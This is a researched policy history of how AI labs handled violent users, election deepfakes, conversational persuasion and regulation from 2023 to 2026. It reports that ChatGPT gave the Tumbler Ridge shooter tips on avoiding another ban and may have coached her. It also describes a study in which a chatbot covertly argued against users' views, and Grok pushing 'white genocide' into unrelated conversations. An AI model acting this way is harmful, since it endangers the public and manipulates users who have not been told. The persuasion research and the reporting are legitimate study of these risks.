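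### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then shot herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police.

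OpenAI confirmed this when O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. The letter said that an automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had then considered banning it and referring it to the police. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

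There were real reasons for a high threshold for police referrals. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 100,000 users a year write alarming things about guns and ten of them will attack someone. Reviewers who recognised nine of the ten, and wrongly suspected only 1% of the others, would report nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Armed officers would go to some of the harmless users' homes because those users had written a short story. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats to the police, many people were angry that it would do so at all. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop hoaxers from impersonating someone and making threats to get that person's home raided. Gizmodo noted that the disclosure came amid reports of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

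But a case that a dozen employees are debating has already been singled out from the 100,000. The threshold also required evidence that a private conversation may never contain, since someone can plan an attack without telling a chatbot when and where it will happen. OpenAI's decision was defensible under its rule, but the rule was too narrow given what the company could observe. Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

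The ban followed the platforms' example but suited this case badly. A social media ban takes away the offender's audience, through which the harm often reaches other people. Van Rootselaar had no audience on ChatGPT. Closing her account cut off any help she was getting through it, but it also stopped OpenAI from seeing what she wrote there and showed her that someone had noticed.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. According to an investigation summarised in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban.

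### New rules for telling the police

In a letter of 26 February, two days after ministers questioned OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa, O'Leary wrote that reviewers no longer needed a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to find a risk of imminent violence, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, local crisis resources in ChatGPT's replies and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger an alert.

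According to the letter, OpenAI had started revising the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when and got no answer. If the looser criteria were in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI had a closed case on file that met them and evidently did not look at it again. Solomon later said that the company would recheck old cases under the new standard, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this in BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

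These commitments were still voluntary. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, pointed out that keeping young people off chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require a chatbot to interrupt any conversation in which a user expresses an intent to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. The law firm notes that companies would have to publish their policies and statistics but would have no duty to report incidents. They would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Digital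 Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Companies would therefore still decide when to call the police, but the public could see the rule they used.

The pressure increased in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone could be held accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

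Several victims and their families have sued OpenAI. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for its policies and for details of the attacker's interactions with its products. OpenAI failed to comply, and in September the commissioner ordered it to produce them. By the end of October, OpenAI had asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order.

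## Elections and AI persuasion, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had worried about automated propaganda since GPT-2, and the 2024 elections were the first large test of whether that worry was justified. More than 40 countries were due to vote that year, and anyone with an internet connection could use far better models than GPT-2. The labs had to write their election rules before anyone had good evidence of how AI could affect an election.

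### What the labs promised for 2024

OpenAI (2024) published its election plan on 15 January. The company kept its ban on political applications because it was still trying to understand how well its tools worked for personalised persuasion. It also barred developers from building chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments, or applications that discouraged people from voting. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, would block requests for images of real people, including candidates. Its images would carry cryptographically signed data about how they were made, in the C2PA format, which many companies share. When Americans asked where or how to vote, ChatGPT would direct them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of state officials who oversee elections.

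A month later, 20 companies announced an accord at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories listed in Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* include AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI, and the social media companies Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X. The number later reached 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

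*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) lists seven goals and eight steps that the companies promised to take "through 2024". Developers would assess their models for election risks and work towards machine-readable labels on realistic images, audio and video. Platforms would seek to detect deceptive material and respond to it, for example by adding context. All the companies would share what they learned and publish their policies. The commitments were voluntary, set no targets or penalties, and did not cover research models or tools sold mainly to businesses.

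The accord also left out text. It defined deceptive AI election content as convincing audio, video and images that fake what candidates or officials look like, say or do, or that mislead people about how to vote. This definition excluded the fake articles and comments that OpenAI had feared in 2019, as well as chatbots that argue for a candidate.

Labs and platforms signed the same document and divided the work between those who make fakes and those who spread them, so the labs were joining the platforms' election work as well as imitating it. The shared document does not show why the labs acted. OpenAI's January plan does not mention 2016 or Facebook. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) compared the labs' position with what social media companies had faced since 2016, but the comparison was the reporter's own. Some of the political pressure on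 the labs did come from people who had also pressed the platforms. Senator Mark Warner, who no longer expected the platforms to take adequate precautions on their own, wrote to technology companies in March 2026 with a list of measures against deceptive election content, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026).

After the November 2024 US election, OpenAI reported that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz, and had directed people to CanIVote.org about a million times. The company also said it had seen no influence operation about the election go viral or build a lasting audience with the help of its models. The refusals show that the filter was working, but they don't measure how much deception it prevented, because some users were surely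 joking and others could use a different image generator.

### The fakes of 2024

The best-known check on the fears of that year is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed all 78 cases in a database that WIRED had compiled from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, and the estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars.

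The News Literacy Project, which catalogued falsehoods about the US election, found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated material. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that propagandists have far more trouble distributing misinformation than producing it, and that it mostly reaches people who already agree with it and want more. Similarly, OpenAI found that the success of comments it linked to the Rybar network depended on which accounts posted them.

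The most notorious case was a robocall in January 2024, in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Regulators fined the political consultant who ordered the call $6 million. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording needed 20 minutes and $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but hardly enough to deter the consultant. PolitiFact also reports that AI did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the elections of 2023 and 2024, concludes that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI.

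A database of known deepfakes leaves out the ones nobody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised by how few there were, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133. For public fakes the omission is a modest problem, because a video has to reach many people to swing a national election, and one of them will usually report it. The cost comparison is weaker. It is little help in judging mass production, because a price of a few hundred dollars per video is low only if someone needs very few of them.

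### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI-generated scenes had become an ordinary part of American campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, counted more than 220 that used AI-generated material, most of them without telling viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the great majority came from Republican campaigns and showed their Democratic opponents in invented situations. Solender (2026) described props in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that included defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

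Unlike the Russian trolls of 2016, the American campaigns and allies behind these ads could be identified without an investigation. They also had money for airtime, so they did not have the trolls' difficulty reaching an audience. Both counts date from October, before the vote, and neither measures whether the ads changed anyone's mind.

The labs' safeguards had improved unevenly. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories but would still make fake election images, and that most could not recognise AI-generated media, even their own.

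OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a new invisible watermark in ChatGPT's images that can survive a screenshot, and a new tool that lets the public check an image. In October OpenAI began answering requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that nobody would mistake the results for photographs. It kept its ban on mass-produced campaign messages but allowed campaigns to use ChatGPT for briefings, translation and everyday writing.

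A watermark helps most voters only if the platform where they see the image detects it and tells them. The Munich accord covered this step, but its commitments ran only through 2024. In April 2026 Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was urging platforms to renew their commitments, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Experts quoted in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) also worried that voters would stop believing genuine recordings. Watermarks do little to prevent this, because real videos don't have them and neither do fakes from tools that don't add them.

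### Persuasion in conversation

Many people can see the same fake post, but it has to compete for attention in a crowded feed and can't reply to a reader who has doubts. A chatbot can spend ten minutes answering one person's objections, and nobody else sees the exchange. In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI had mostly prepared for large quantities of text. Two sets of large experiments on persuasion through conversation appeared only in December 2025, in *Science* and *Nature*.

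*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint and later published in *Science*, reports experiments involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Other participants, chosen at random, had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 means that the average moved ten points, not that one person in ten changed sides.

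The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points, and GPT-4.5 shifted them by between 10 and 11. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same kind of model. Conversation was more effective than the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

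Personalization and model scale increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Further training aimed at persuasion and a simple instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence helped most. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The further training also worked on small models. With a second model picking its most persuasive replies, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o.

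Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share fell to 62%, against 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, which the researchers estimated would move people by about 16 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. The inaccuracy more likely arose because a model pushed to produce as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones.

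In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested the same thing with real candidates. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. Among more than 2,300 Americans, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with roughly 1,500 and 2,100 participants, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The American effects were small compared with those in *Science*, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump, but still larger than researchers usually find for television advertising. In an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots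 can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) noted that the models made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report. They asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Campaigns may therefore get more from using chatbots to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

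Much of AI's advantage over human persuaders comes from speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

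### How often such conversations happen

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI. The effect on an electorate depends on how many people do so unpaid. If 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject was relevant. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

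One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Measured as support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation produced a shift of about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion about 1.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But rarity explains only part of the result, because a passing remark is also much less persuasive than an argument. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 on those who heard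 the argument because of the experiment, still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they consider it biased.

This is the best evidence against the more dramatic fears, though it covers only one issue, on which few Americans have firm views. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. Unpaid political conversations also seem rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on whom to vote for in about 0.01%. Claude has so many users that even these shares represent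 many conversations, and a shift of 1 point could decide a close election.

### OpenAI drops persuasion from its pre-release tests

OpenAI made its most important decision about persuasion in December 2023, before most of these results were available. Its first Preparedness Framework named persuasion as one of four dangers to test for before releasing a model, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The company promised not to release a model it rated above "medium" on any of them. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for the rest.

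OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, no longer covered persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI therefore moved the danger it had taken most directly from the 2016 election out of its system for severe risks and into its version of trust and safety.

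An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and much vaguer than help with a chemical or biological attack, and that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. Another possible argument is that persuasion is often harmless or good. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and evaluators can't distinguish that from propaganda using a test score.

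Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, thought it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping a risk just as their models approached it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks to research. He considered its inclusion one of the old framework's advantages over other labs' frameworks.

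Later evidence mostly supports OpenAI on how severe the danger is. The effects of AI persuasion fade over months and depend on conversations that people rarely start, and hidden persuasion barely worked in the field. These findings don't suggest a danger like that of an engineered pathogen. Usage rules also address who is using the model and on whom, which a test before release can't.

Researchers from universities and the British government's AI Security Institute have repeatedly measured AI persuasion, using control groups and published methods, which undercuts the claim that it is too hard to measure. In a direct comparison, they found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points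 lower in the newer version. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework less than three weeks after that version's date. Monitoring customers for political campaigning would not have revealed these differences, because they came from the model itself.

Rules for customers also don't stop a company from steering its own users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids this kind of manipulation, but it is a promise the company makes about its own conduct. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can check such promises, because a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes, and auditors can ask it the same questions every week and compare the answers.

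OpenAI had good reason to stop letting a persuasion score block a release, but not to stop testing for persuasion. It could have kept measuring persuasiveness and accuracy and published the results with each model, at little cost compared with training one. Instead, the public learned how persuasive and accurate the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was from outside researchers, months after people had started using it.

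## Public appeals for regulation and the record since 2023

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, senators of both parties said they had made mistakes over social media and did not want to repeat them with AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the hearing to ask Congress for a law that would require testing. In 2025 OpenAI could drop persuasion from its pre-release tests because no American law required such tests.

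### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and that it had to act on AI before the threats became real. Axios (2023) put "social media regrets" first in its list of the day's themes.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators had different failures in mind. Richard Durbin regretted that Congress had given online platforms immunity in Section 230 to let a new industry grow. Lindsey Graham described a mother who complains three times that bullies are using an app against her child, gets no answer, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. Alex Padilla brought up the platforms' neglect of languages other than English. Chris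 Coons said Congress had struggled even to open the platforms' algorithms to inspection.

Altman shared the regret about social media but rejected the comparison with AI. When Durbin said he was not happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." When Amy Klobuchar asked about false information on polling places, he told her that "this is not social media" and that AI needed a different response. He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and that the text reaches others only if someone posts it. He also said that OpenAI did not depend on advertising, though he would not promise that it never would.

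In his written testimony Altman suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Under questioning he also proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He thought it would be easiest to decide which models needed a licence by the amount of computing used in training, but he preferred to go by what a model could do. His first example of a capability that should require a licence was persuading or manipulating people, a danger OpenAI later removed from its own framework. His second was helping to create new biological agents.

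Sam Altman wanted the burden of regulation to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on start-ups, researchers or open-source projects. He was also thinking mainly of future systems, and told Senator Mazie Hirono that current models did not need a licensing agency.

Despite the friendly mood, witnesses and senators disagreed about whether a new agency should regulate AI. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, supported an agency but warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own rules. He said burdensome rules might do little except keep out small competitors. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually came to be controlled by those they regulated, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal said an agency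 without enough scientific expertise could not keep up with the companies' scientists.

The hearing clearly shows that the techlash shaped how senators thought about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that it shaped OpenAI's thinking. Altman was speaking to legislators who had just told him what they regretted. He justified licensing by the power of future AI, and the precedent he cited was the International Atomic Energy Agency.

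### Facebook's earlier requests

Facebook had already asked for regulation several times when Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for it. In April 2018, days before he first testified to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to require online political ads to disclose who paid for them. In March 2019 he wrote in The Washington Post that governments should set rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Two years later he proposed that platforms keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, while many smaller rivals would have had to build them.

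Congress enacted none of these ideas, so Facebook gained some credit for wanting rules without having to follow any new federal ones. Meanwhile, it spent almost $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020 alone.

Altman's request can be read the same way. A licence would have made it harder for newcomers to catch up, and praising a future agency committed OpenAI to nothing in 2023. There is also a good case that he meant it. A lab that fears an accident, and fears that careful companies will lose to careless ones, has good reason to want rules that bind them all. Altman had called superhuman AI a grave threat to humanity years before OpenAI had a product to protect. Marcus, who was not an ally, sat next to Altman and told the senators that Altman's fears were obviously sincere.

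A sincere person can still run a company that lobbies for its own advantage, so the more useful evidence is how each company acted when a particular rule would soon burden it.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called a critical step. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised to test models for dangers such as help with weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, label generated images and audio, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to empower their trust-and-safety teams, using the social media platforms' term for this work.

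*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had fulfilled them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%.

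Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering trust-and-safety teams. To earn it, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI, which had recruited experienced people from Facebook and published regular threat reports, did not qualify. The companies did worst on protecting weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (The study's text also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most two-thirds each.)

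The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, so a company that guards its weights well but sensibly says little about how could score low. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling images and audio, several of them because they made no models that produce either. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better partly because the promises already suited the way they worked.

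The commitments had one advantage over legislation, which is usually slow. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that voluntary promises let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. This turned out to be partly true, since California later required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several labs had already promised to write.

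### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that develops safety practices, funds research and helps its members share information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum resembles GIFCT, the platforms' counter-terrorism body. Large companies set up both under political pressure, and both are small groups of competitors that share warnings. But GIFCT has opened up more. Its board consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two companies elected by the wider membership, according to GIFCT's *Governance*, and a committee from civil society, governments and international bodies advises it. The six board members in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) all work for its member companies, mostly in policy jobs. The Forum's operating revenue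 was $3 million in 2025, which is small for an industry of this size, although it also manages a separate research fund of about $12 million.

The Forum's members took until March 2025, some 20 months, to sign an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards, but gave no figures. GIFCT's members can match a terrorist video against a shared fingerprint, but a shared jailbreak takes more work to act on, because each lab must find out whether it works on its own models and then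 train or filter against it.

The members also have commercial reasons to cooperate. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to detect rivals, especially in China, who were training imitations of their models on the models' answers. Such copying may be a security risk, but it also costs the American labs money.

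In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* named aviation and nuclear energy as the industries to learn from. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) had examined the same two. The Forum does not cite the social media platforms when it explains its own design, so its likeness to GIFCT is only the weakest grade of evidence for the techlash's influence. The Forum also lacks the regulatory backing of its chosen examples. An American airline or nuclear plant that takes part in a voluntary safety scheme still answers to a regulator that can ground its aircraft or shut its reactor.

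In the same brief, the Forum argued that sharing a warning with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to the government, and that the law should define reportable incidents narrowly. Both points are reasonable, since companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, and too many trivial reports can hide a serious one. But an industry that wanted to tell regulators as little as possible would ask for the same things.

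### State laws and the attempt to override them

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious American attempt to impose legal requirements on frontier labs. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

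OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic at first asked for amendments, including dropping a proposed state agency and penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

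OpenAI's objection was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency, but its next steps are harder to reconcile with that request. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the government in their place. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Altman stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow America down, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also said it would be disastrous to require government approval before the release of powerful models. This was a change from 2023, when he had recommended licensing that is difficult to distinguish from such approval. Axios had suggested that year that lawmakers might turn on Altman as they had on Zuckerberg, but they were still mostly friendly in 2025.

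He may have sincerely changed his mind. OpenAI had come to expect gradual progress instead of a sudden leap, and the hearing was about competition with China. But a company that still wanted binding rules could have proposed a federal law before asking Washington to override state laws.

That spring the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had questioned Altman in 2023, argued that Congress should not block the states before it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. The memory of social media directly affected AI law because Congress's failure to act on the platforms had weakened its case for telling the states to wait.

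Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI, which did not endorse it, had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's full requirements.

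New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025 Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, complained that the version the legislature had passed was too broad and might hurt small companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, denied this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. That month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

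OpenAI's record since 2024 better fits the less flattering reading. The company supported regulation in general, opposed the first strict bill, and accepted a state law once that law was mild and similar to the one California had already passed. Anthropic's record is stronger evidence of sincerity, but not proof. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to capture regulation. But SB 53 places its main duties on large companies such as Anthropic and spares most start-ups. Anthropic already did much of what the law required, however, so endorsing it required little change, and the company had helped to soften the tougher bill.

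Even if Anthropic is sincere, that would be little evidence that the techlash influenced it. In July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal again warned against repeating the delay in regulating social media, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office. Amodei was a witness at the hearing, but his main warning was that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. Meta, which suffered most from the backlash, has been among the companies least willing to accept new rules for AI.

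### Campaign money and the new Congress

The disagreement moved into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group that campaigned against strict AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not strictly represent OpenAI's policy. The group's first target was Bores, a candidate for Congress. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into campaign groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This donation is the strongest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, because it meant openly opposing allies of the administration and peers of its own investors. It also bought Anthropic influence over the rules it would have to follow.

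Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well, though AI seemed to have decided few races. A group can also do well by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

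| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
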